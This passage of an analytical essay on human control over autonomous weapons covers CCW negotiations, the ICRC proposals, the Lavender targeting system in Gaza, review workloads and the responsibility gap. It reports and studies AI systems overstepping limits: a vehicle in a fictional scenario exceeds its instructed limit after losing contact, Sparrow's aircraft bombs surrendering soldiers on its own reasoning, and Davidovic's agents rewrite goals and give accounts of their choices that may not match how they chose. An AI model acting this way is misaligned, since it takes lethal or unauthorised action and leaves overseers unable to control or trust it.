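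The directive leaves the main question open for the officer with the morning drone. She complies if her judgment about the road, the hours and the weapon was appropriate, and her own superiors decide whether it was.

### The text that states negotiated

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all the treaty's member states, met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on a set of possible rules for "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

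The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has two tiers. It prohibits some weapons outright, including any whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For the rest it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states "should" ensure through several measures:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
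- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself

None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had asked delegates whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand. The draft implies that they can, because limiting the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself means allowing some.

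The limits address the problem Asaro raises, since they restrict how much killing one decision can authorise. A drone that may attack one truck, on two kilometres of road, within ten minutes leaves much less to chance than one that searches for targets until noon. But the draft gives no figures for these limits, so each state would set its own.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) also criticised the draft for telling states to ensure human judgement and control without clearly forbidding weapons that lack them. The organisation objected to the removal of an earlier requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to its users, though similar wording was back by July.

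The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human control was the most contested part, and a delegate from Panama called the paragraphs on it the heart of the discussion, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep the paragraph on the human role. In den Bosch told a later meeting that the final text retains a requirement of control and human judgement. Austria welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

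Governments also disagree about what they agreed to. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. In the same United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explains that whether the definition covers a weapon depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. It also depends on whether the people planning the attack have identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, or have given the weapon only a category within which to find its own targets. The definition covers weapons that work from a category.

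By that reading, the Ukrainian pilot who selects a car on his monitor and then lets his drone fly the last 500 metres alone is not using an autonomous weapon. The ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar were autonomous weapons, if they did what Kokhanovskyy said. The officer's morning drone was one too, because "any military truck" is a category of target.

### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that target people. It and the UN secretary-general called for this ban in August 2026, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

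The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) includes a clause that would prohibit weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, and weapons whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not put civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It adds that police forces and armed groups could also acquire these weapons.

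Another clause would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects are lawful targets only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon trained to recognise the bus cannot detect when it stops being a lawful target. Earlier drafts of the UN text contained such a restriction, but the draft of July 2026 did not. No version that the ICRC discusses banned weapons that target people.

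Under the clause, an autonomous weapon could not attack the truck beside the farmhouse if it is an ordinary lorry carrying shells, because such a lorry is a military objective only by its use. A person would have to choose it as a target. If a tank stood there instead, a machine could find and destroy it without anyone choosing it, even though three or four people are inside.

The ICRC's rule therefore protects people from mistaken identity better than it protects them from being killed without anyone's decision. Asaro's duty covers the tank crew, but the ICRC's proposal lets a machine kill them because soldiers in a tank are lawful targets and hard to confuse with anyone else. This seems a sensible place to draw the line for protecting civilians, but it does not preserve reluctance to kill enemy soldiers inside a vehicle.

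### Reviewing the weapon before anyone uses it

States also apply human judgment long before a battle, when their lawyers review a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but conducts reviews under its own policy.

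The rolling text would have all states carry out such reviews and re-examine a weapon after any modification that significantly affects how it identifies, selects or engages targets. That would cover the software update that turns an aid to pilots into an autonomous weapon, if the state using it acknowledges that the change is significant. States review their own weapons, and the text only encourages them to share their methods, with exceptions for security and trade secrets. Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol either, said that each country would conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

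A good weapons review can keep an unreliable weapon out of service, which an officer at a screen cannot do. But the reviewers judge how the weapon performs in tests, and they cannot know who will be at the target in a particular attack.

| Rule or proposal | Must a person approve each attack? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Asaro's duty | Yes | A human finds each killing legally and morally legitimate |
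| US Directive 3000.09 | No | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate" judgment |
| UN text of December 2025 | No | Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks |
| ICRC proposals | In effect, unless the target is a military object by nature | No autonomous attacks on people, and no unpredictable weapons |
| Legal review | No | Lawyers check the weapon before troops use it |

### Two conditions for meaningful control

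Campaigners began to demand "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the phrase spread partly because people could use it without defining it. Hepworth and colleagues find four elements that recur in later definitions. Operators need training and clear information, and they need the means and time to intervene. The weapon must behave predictably in tests, and someone must be accountable throughout its life. The UN group has since replaced "meaningful" with "context-appropriate", though the ICRC still uses the older phrase.

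Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers then at Delft, proposed a more basic account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They apply it to the whole system, including the people, the machine and the procedures that connect them, and they set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons. If the reasons for attacking disappear, or a strong reason against it arises, the system behaves differently.
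- **Tracing:** what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who designed or used it, who understands what it can do, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose a pilot sends a Lupynis, a Ukrainian drone that takes over steering for the last 500 metres, at a truck beside a farmhouse. While the pilot steers, the system meets the tracking condition, because if a child runs out of the house, the pilot sees her and turns the drone away. After lock-on, the drone follows the image of the truck for about 18 seconds. If jamming has cut the link, it will keep flying even if the child runs out or the driver climbs down with his hands up, so the system no longer responds to the reasons that would have stopped the pilot.

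A bullet doesn't respond to reasons either, but it usually arrives within a second or two. The failure is more serious when the delay is longer, because more can change before impact. Designers could partly fix this by making the drone veer off when it recognises a person near the vehicle. The system would then track one more human reason, with no human involved at that moment.

The drone does better on tracing. The pilot chose this truck, watched the drone lock on to it, and knows that a drone without a link cannot be called back. That is enough if the pilot also knows how often the lock jumps to the wrong object. If the manufacturer has wrongly told the unit that this never happens, the pilot does not understand the weapon well enough, and perhaps nobody in the army does.

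Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that either condition is met. An officer who approves whatever the software marks with a red square, without knowing how the software chose it, is in the loop but does not meet the tracing condition. The account is more useful than a rule about approval because it identifies what approval is supposed to accomplish. It is also harder to enforce, because an inspector can check whether an officer pressed a button but would need to question her at length to find out what she understood.

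### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues, researchers at Australian universities and RAND Australia, think control is the wrong goal. They see little point in building an autonomous machine and then supervising it so closely that it cannot act on its own. Close supervision also depends on a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam, and it gives up the speed that armies wanted from the machine.

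Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" instead. The term comes from an earlier paper by Kate Devitt, who suggested that commanders write instructions in advance for what a machine may do, much as patients write instructions for their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army, and would treat the machine as a subordinate. In mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the limits, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it.

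They illustrate this with a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander tells a driverless vehicle to take him to a field hospital. It offers three routes, and she picks a partly covered track. She tells it to put concealment ahead of speed and to notify her with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. Partway through the detour, the message reaches the commander and she approves, and the soldier reaches surgery.

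The paper treats the detour as a success for mission command, but the machine also exceeded its limit when it lost contact, and the commander approved this afterwards. That does little harm when the result is a slightly longer drive. If the limit had been "report to me before attacking anything within 200 metres of a house", the commander would have been approving a strike that had already killed people. The story involves no attack, so it leaves out the decision that led people to demand human control.

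Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that mission command also relies on qualities that machines lack. They compare the practice of several Western armies and, drawing on earlier work, list mutual trust as inapplicable to machines, and shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative as only partly applicable. A human lieutenant ordered to "stop supplies on that road" knows without being told that the commander doesn't want her to burn a farmhouse to do it. She is also reluctant to burn it herself. Hepworth and colleagues would replace this understanding and reluctance with joint training and with constraints and preferences that designers build in, but they list the design of such guardrails as an unsolved problem.

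Their strongest point is that commanders have never controlled each shot, and that armies have long experience of assigning responsibility for what subordinates do. But when a commander gives orders to a soldier, either of them can show moral restraint. When the subordinate is a machine, only the commander can, and she is further from the killing than a soldier would be.

### When software decides what the human sees

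Both control and command assume that the human understands the situation. Davidovic argues that the human would lose that understanding if language-model agents combined intelligence from many sources and managed the search for targets, even if a person approved every strike. She notes that the March 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon revealed how widely the US military already uses and plans to use language models.

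She identifies four abilities that make such agents attractive to armies and also shift judgment away from people. Suppose a commander tells an agent to find the truck supplying an enemy battery.

The agent acts on its own initiative, deciding which sensors to send and when it needs to ask a human. It also interprets what it receives. If a patrol reports a "small convoy" and a drone shows four vehicles, the agent decides what the difference means. It breaks the order into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes, and the commander may never see those goals. It also updates its memory. If tree shade changed the colour of a similar truck last time, the agent may accept a poorer match today, so two situations that look identical to the commander could lead to different recommendations.

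As a modest minimum, Davidovic requires that human judgment be part of the explanation of what happened. If someone asks why a bomb fell on this truck and not another, an honest answer should refer to what a person thought. When an AI agent has gathered, selected and interpreted the evidence, she argues that the agent's choices mostly explain the strike and the officer's signature explains little.

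Davidovic answers three objections. One is that people already exercised judgment when they built and tested the agent. She agrees that humans need not decide at every step, but thinks these people are too far from the result. An agent that rewrites its own goals and draws on new memories can end up doing things that neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's can explain.

Another objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. She takes this more seriously, but doubts anyone could follow so many rapid decisions without a second AI system to interpret them. The human would then be judging whether the second system was doing its job, and would know even less about the truck.

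Davidovic uses a comparison to answer the last objection, that an officer still makes the final decision. A police officer tells a prosecutor that a man resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives him an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. She signed the papers, but the mistake happened because the police officer left out the video.

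The comparison is persuasive about where the error came from, but it also shows that the problem is older than AI, since commanders have always depended on staff who choose what to show them. A commander can question a human analyst, who knows what he left out and may feel bad about it. The new difficulty is that an AI agent's account of how it chose what to show may not match how it actually chose.

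Davidovic's conclusion is too strong for cases where the approver has information that the agent did not select. The drone crew members Campo interviewed stopped strikes because of something they saw themselves. An officer who watches unedited video of the farmhouse can contradict the agent's summary, and if she calls off the strike, the people there are alive because of her judgment. Her approval loses its effect when she has only the summary, or when the agent also chooses which video she sees. A rule that required independent evidence would therefore do more to preserve restraint than one that required only a signature.

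She thinks a ban on such agents should ideally be considered but is unrealistic now. She recommends tougher testing, with people and agents working together, and core instructions that no language model interprets. Where human judgment cannot have any real effect, she would stop relying on it, because a formal sign-off is "little more than window-dressing" and distracts from other safeguards. One risk of this advice is that a government that wants fewer restrictions could drop the human decision and never build the other safeguards.

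### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's members had the experts' report when they met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

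The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections. In September it had told the other members that human control matters but that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. It had also said that these weapons could bring humanitarian advantages.

On 21 November the conference settled on a compromise under which the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 working out an instrument, and states will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while conceding that it could also be seen as falling short. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC regretted that states had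 not agreed to negotiate a binding text.

The result follows from the CCW's procedure. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, and the 98 states on the campaigners' list could not outvote the United States or Russia. The rule also affects the wording long before a final decision. A delegation can refuse to agree unless a clause it dislikes is removed, and the remaining phrases are often ones that each government can read in its own way. For example, Austria can read "context-appropriate" as a demand for control, while Türkiye can read it as permission to authorise a mission in advance.

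Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after CCW talks had failed to produce a ban. Such a treaty could contain the ICRC's clauses in full. But the United States and Russia joined neither of the earlier treaties and would probably stay out of one on autonomous weapons too. Supporters therefore have to choose between a weak rule that covers the main military powers and a strong one that does not bind them. A strong rule might still influence armies outside it by making the weapons disreputable and harder to sell.

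Public opinion favours restrictions, at least in the abstract. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries published in 2021, about three in five people opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. About two-thirds of those opponents objected that machines should not be allowed to kill, which is close to Asaro's view. Support for restrictions may not last through a war. In survey experiments with Americans in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that two conditions common in wartime made people more favourable to such weapons. People became much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops, and more supportive of developing them when other countries might do so.

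### Deciding without reluctance

These rules and proposals concern who decides, when, and with what information, but none requires the person who decides to feel the barrier to killing. If Cushman and colleagues are right that pressing a button may not arouse that barrier, entering a road's coordinates and a mission's end time is unlikely to arouse it either.

Humanitarian law requires someone to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. But if a commander may make that assessment once for a whole mission, she weighs an estimate of how many civilians use a road, not the harm to a particular family on it. The UN text of December 2025 comes closest to calling for more, with its references to "due regard for ethical considerations" and to measures that reduce automation bias "as much as possible". An army can satisfy this wording with a training course and a paragraph in a manual, and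 no inspector can check how much regard an officer gave to ethics.

The rules still matter for restraint, because a person who has to decide can also refuse. The 22 drone crew members who delayed or refused a strike could do so because their air force needed them to fire. A rule that keeps someone in that position preserves the chance to hold back, but doesn't make the person use it. An officer may have complied with every rule that states have agreed on even if she feels nothing as she approves the strike on the truck and gives the farmhouse no further thought once the estimate is on file.

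## When approval becomes a formality

Most rules that require a human decision set no minimum time for making it. Officers comply with these rules whether they have twenty minutes to question the evidence for a strike or only twenty seconds, in which they can do little except agree. The best-known example of such hurried approval involves Lavender, a program the Israeli military used in Gaza from the autumn of 2023 to mark people as suspected militants.

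### Lavender

The main account comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They spoke anonymously to the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, and *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reports what they said.

The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. Before each strike, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and establish that he was at home. Staff could manage this for a few dozen men. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a target who could be bombed at home. It had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were.

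To supply names, Lavender drew on mass surveillance of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their research on Lavender, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explain that the software starts from a small number of confirmed militants and rates everyone else by statistical similarity to them. The scores become a list of targets only when somebody sets a threshold.

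A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days when no one met that threshold, the army attacked people with lower scores because superiors kept shouting for more targets. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90 per cent had a connection to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without asking why the software had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to his voice, because the military wings have no women. He thought he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

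This check could not protect a man the software had marked by mistake. According to B., the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Lavender also marked police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant.

Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's house. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night. Three of the officers said it used unguided bombs for junior men to save the expensive ones.

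The officers also described a fixed allowance for civilian deaths. During the first weeks, an attack on a junior militant was allowed to kill up to 15 civilians according to one officer, or 20 according to another. The army several times authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians in an attack on a senior commander. In the American campaign against Islamic State, General Peter Gersten needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and the usual allowance for a strike on a low-level commander was zero.

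The officers said that nobody judged proportionality case by case for junior targets, because the allowance had settled it in advance. But B. recalled that when the allowance fell to five after the first week, attacks became "really difficult" because the officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. By his account, the lower limit in the order prevented strikes that his own 20-second check would have let through. The army later raised the limit again.

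B. trusted the software more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said it "did it coldly", and that this made the work easier. But a procedure that keeps an officer from acting in rage may also remove the reluctance that would have made him check again.

### The military's denial and later evidence

The Israeli military (IDF) described Lavender very differently to the *Guardian*, calling it "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and saying that being in it did not make anyone a confirmed target. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected advantage and civilian harm of each strike. It also said most of its munitions were precision-guided, and rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens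 of thousands of people in their homes.

Some of this fits the officers' account, since directives can require an examination that hurried staff cut to a few seconds. The denial about prediction is harder to accept. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a system that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants. He said his staff set the threshold for attack, though he stressed that people make the final decision. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

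One of the officers said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two at the start of the war, but others said the automatic use of Lavender's lists began about two weeks in. So it is unclear how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked after a check of 20 seconds or less. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully test such claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

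Later reporting supports the part about civilian deaths best. A December 2024 *New York Times* investigation drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped select and vet targets. It found that within hours of the Hamas attack, the military began to let strikes on relatively low-level Hamas members endanger up to 20 civilians, according to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. Country News reported that the military acknowledged its rules of engagement had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

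Evidence about the software's accuracy is less direct. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that an internal database listed about 8,900 militants as killed by May 2025, and infers the 83% in its title from that number. That percentage covers the whole war, including ground fighting and strikes that had nothing to do with Lavender, so it cannot be used as an error rate for the software.

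The newest testimony is in the documentary *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), which draws on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham also wrote the 2024 article, and some of the soldiers' statements had already appeared in his reporting, so the film is not fully independent confirmation. One officer said that in hundreds of cases he had known a family was going about its normal life in the house, perhaps with a television on or a baby crying. He cleared the strikes anyway, explaining that "the objective is to destroy".

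If that is accurate, more time would not have changed this officer's decisions. He already had the information a careful review is supposed to produce, and he was following what he took to be the campaign's purpose. Lavender's 20-second reviews are evidence that speed can remove judgment from a decision, but the officers' superiors had removed some of it before the reviews began, by setting the allowance and demanding more targets.

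### The arithmetic of review

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a commentary in +972, traces the demand for targets to Israel's leaders. Two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. By day 35 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. The average was nearly 430 a day, counting buildings as well as people.

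Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets a day and each should get 20 minutes of review. The reviews would take about 333 hours, which would require 42 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish them within one shift. The table applies both review speeds to this invented example and to Lavender's reported peak.

| Nominations | At 20 seconds each | At 20 minutes each |
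|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (illustrative) | 5.6 hours, less than one shift | 333 hours, 42 shifts |
| 37,000 (Lavender's peak) | 206 hours, 26 shifts | 12,333 hours, 1,542 shifts |

An army that buys the software to save labour will not want to hire 42 reviewers to check it. It will be tempted to shorten the review, especially if the first few hundred checks go well.

Now suppose that one nomination in ten is wrong and that reviewers catch 40 per cent of the errors. Both figures are again illustrative, although the first matches the error rate reported for Lavender. Of the 1,000 nominations, 100 are wrong, and the reviewers stop 40 of these and approve 60. If they also approve every correct nomination, about 6 per cent of the approved targets are wrong, compared with 10 per cent of nominations before review.

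A slower staff that received 100 nominations a day, ten of them wrong, and caught 80 per cent of the errors would approve two wrong targets a day. The faster staff handles ten times as many nominations but approves thirty times as many wrong ones, because higher volume brings more errors and leaves less time to find each one.

The reported error rate of 10 per cent may also be too low. The sample measured whether people had a connection to Hamas, which is a looser test than whether they were fighters. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative". Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less and are more likely to be civilians, so an error rate measured at one threshold is a poor guide to a list made at a lower one. Even if the rate held for all 37,000 people, it would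 mean 3,700 mistakes, and checking that the target was male would have caught none of the men among them.

The allowance for civilian deaths multiplies in the same way. A thousand strikes, each with an allowance of 15, permit up to 15,000 civilian deaths. This is a ceiling, not an estimate, but no officer ever has to decide whether 15,000 would be acceptable. Ben Daniel argues that the law applies to attacks one at a time, so a process that produces thousands of attacks can look lawful at each step while nobody judges the total.

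### Measuring what the person adds

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018), two engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose a way to quantify how much an approving officer contributes. Their measure is how much of the outcome remains uncertain to someone who already knows the machine's output. On this measure, the officer contributes nothing if the output fully predicts the outcome.

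They measure uncertainty with Shannon entropy, written H. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0. For a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the decision to an operator, Y is the machine's classification ("target" or "not a target") and Z is the outcome (attack or no attack). The person's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once Y is known, and the denominator is the uncertainty before anything is known. The ratio ranges from 0, when the machine's output completely determines the outcome, to 1, when it has no bearing on the outcome.

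In the simplest case, the machine gives each answer half the time and the person departs from either answer equally often. Attack and no attack are then equally common, so H(Z) is 1. If *d* is the share of cases in which the person departs from the machine, the score is

−*d* log₂ *d* − (1 − *d*) log₂(1 − *d*)

A person who departs from the machine in 10 per cent of cases scores about 0.47, and one who departs in 1 per cent scores about 0.08.

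Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share is often low even when people have the last word, and that policies of keeping a human in the loop are therefore misleading. They assume a rational operator who knows how good the machine is. When the machine is much better than she is, it usually makes sense for her to follow it, and doing so lowers her share.

The formula does not measure whether the departures are right. Suppose two officers each reject 40 of the 1,000 nominations in the earlier example. The first rejects 40 real errors, while the second picks 40 nominations at random and rejects about four errors and 36 correct nominations. Both get the same score, but the first approves 60 wrong targets and the second about 96. In the simplest case, an officer who ignored the evidence and tossed a coin over every target would score a perfect 1, while one who investigated each target for an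 hour and nearly always found the machine right would score close to 0.

The score also depends on which cases one counts. Officers using Lavender saw only people the software had already marked as targets. Since its output was the same for all of them, knowing it removes no uncertainty about an officer's decision, and an officer who rejected only 1 per cent of them would score 1. If one counts all 2.3 million people in Gaza, most of whom the software had excluded without any officer looking, the same officer scores about 0.01. The second calculation describes the division of labour much better, but an inspector cannot tell from the formula which one to use.

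Douer and Meyer present the model as an initial step, and in a follow-up, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), they describe the work as a proof of concept. The model assumes stable conditions, an assumption that fails if the threshold moves with the day's supply of targets. The measure is useful as a warning sign. If a unit's approvals follow the software almost perfectly, someone should find out whether the software is that good or the officers have stopped looking. It would be dangerous to make the measure a standard that units must meet, because the easiest way to raise a low score is to reject people at random.

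### Limits on pace and volume

The most direct remedy is a cap on how many strikes one person may approve. At 20 minutes each, an officer can review 24 targets in an eight-hour shift. A unit with ten such officers could approve at most 240 a day, however many names the software produced. An officer could also cite the cap when a superior shouts for more targets. The cap has to count the people attacked rather than the signatures, because otherwise a large batch of targets could pass as one decision. One of Abraham's sources said he had once added about 1,200 targets to the tracking system on his own initiative, because the number of attacks was falling.

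A minimum review time is easier to evade, since an officer can leave the file open without reading it. It also does little good when there is nothing to examine. B. could have spent 20 minutes listening to a man's voice and still not have learned whether the phone had belonged to someone else. A better rule would list what the officer must establish, such as who is using the phone now and who else is in the house, and allow as much time as that takes. The army's old procedure for senior commanders worked this way.

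Adding a second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. If each catches 40 per cent of the errors independently, 36 of the 100 wrong nominations get past both, compared with 60 for one reviewer. If they read the same summary, they will tend to miss the same errors, and each may relax because the other is there. The second reviewer should see the raw intelligence without the software's score or the first reviewer's answer. A separate review nearly doubles the work, so an army short of analysts might reserve it for strikes on homes.

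Test cases with known errors directly measure how often officers reject wrong nominations, which the ResQu score cannot do. Supervisors slip in nominations they know to be wrong, such as a file on a man whose phone changed hands, and record how many the officers reject. The system must block these cases from reaching a pilot. A single officer's result means little, because someone who catches 8 of 20 could have a true rate of roughly 20 to 60 per cent. Results for a whole unit over a month would be informative.

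The tests need to continue long after training. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. Spatola, a social psychologist writing about civilian agencies, recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure. Holbrook's volunteers, who often gave way to a robot that disagreed at random, had used it for only a few minutes.

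The tests share a weakness with Lavender's own accuracy check, which is that somebody has to decide what counts as an error. If the army regards civil defence workers as militants, it will not include them among the wrong nominations, and a unit could pass every test while approving attacks on them.

If armies published override rates, the share of recommendations that officers reject, along with the test case results, outsiders could see whether approval had become automatic. A rate near zero across thousands of strikes would be hard to explain unless the software were nearly perfect. But the rate means little without the test results, because the two officers in the earlier example have the same override rate. Armies will object that publishing this information would tell an enemy how they work. They could give the figures to a parliamentary committee or an independent inspector instead,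 though the public would then have to trust that body.

All five measures check only whether the officer applied the rules, not the rules themselves. If an order allows 15 civilian deaths for each junior militant, a careful officer who has confirmed the man's identity and counted 12 relatives in the house will still approve the strike. B. recalled that a limit of five stopped attacks, which suggests that lowering the allowance could save more lives than lengthening the review. A commander can lower the allowance simply by giving an order.

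### When the slower side loses

Armies object that an enemy who checks less will act first and win. The commander of Unit 8200 made a version of this argument in a 2021 book published under a pen name. He called people a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, and wrote that no number of staff could produce enough targets per day.

The objection is right about missile defence. An incoming missile gives a ship's crew only seconds to respond, and if an officer had to approve each shot of the Phalanx gun, the missile might hit before she did. The main danger is that the target is an aircraft with people in it, and the crew can reduce that risk beforehand by choosing when to switch the gun to automatic.

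The argument is much weaker for planned strikes on people at home. By the officers' account, the software waited for the marked man to enter his house, which could take hours or days, long enough for somebody to spend 20 minutes on his file. The officers also said the army preferred to attack these men at home because they were easier to find there, and that there was no fighting in the houses. One source called the junior men "garbage targets". Another said the army soon stopped bombing them, mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Since the army could do without these strikes, it could have delayed them to check names.

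One officer who defended the lists said that in war there is no time to investigate every target, so an army has to accept some mistakes. He has a point, because a junior fighter left alive may shoot at soldiers the following week, and thousands of such fighters matter. But this is a reason to hire more reviewers, or to attack fighters when they are fighting, and it does not justify spending only 20 seconds checking each man.

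Some targets fall between missile defence and planned strikes. A rocket crew, for example, can fire and drive away within minutes. A 20-minute review would let the crew escape, and its next rocket might kill someone. But an officer who has just watched the crew fire has better evidence than any similarity score. An army could therefore allow quick approval of strikes on people seen attacking, and require the slow review for people who only appear on a list.

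## Making someone answer for a killing

One purpose of accountability is to make people more careful beforehand. An officer who expects questions next week about why she approved a strike has a reason to look more closely today. Another purpose is to assign blame afterwards, so that a family who lost a child can learn who was at fault and perhaps see that person punished. One process may not serve both purposes. A trial five years after a strike may give the family justice, but it may not change how anyone approves strikes in the meantime. A weekly review of approvals may make a whole staff more careful without punishing anyone.

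Making someone answer for a killing preserves moral restraint directly only through its effect on people who are still deciding. Blame helps if they expect it when they decide and believe that taking care will protect them from it. But most of the philosophical and legal debate is about blame because, when a machine takes part in a killing, nobody seems to deserve it.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

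The philosopher Robert Sparrow described this problem in *Killer Robots* (2007), and *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) sets out his argument step by step. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that nothing malfunctioned and that the AI recognised the surrender but bombed the soldiers for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

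Sparrow then looks for someone to blame. The programmers built a system that learns from experience, so they could not foresee this decision. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander sent the aircraft out but could not control its choice of target. The machine made the choice, but Sparrow thinks moral responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which a machine has caused a wrongful death and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

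The argument rests on the principle that people deserve blame only for what they could control. A driver whose wheel comes off is not to blame for the crash if he had the car checked regularly and could not have seen it coming. Sparrow adds that soldiers can fight justly only if someone can answer for the deaths they cause. He concludes that armies should not use weapons that make this impossible.

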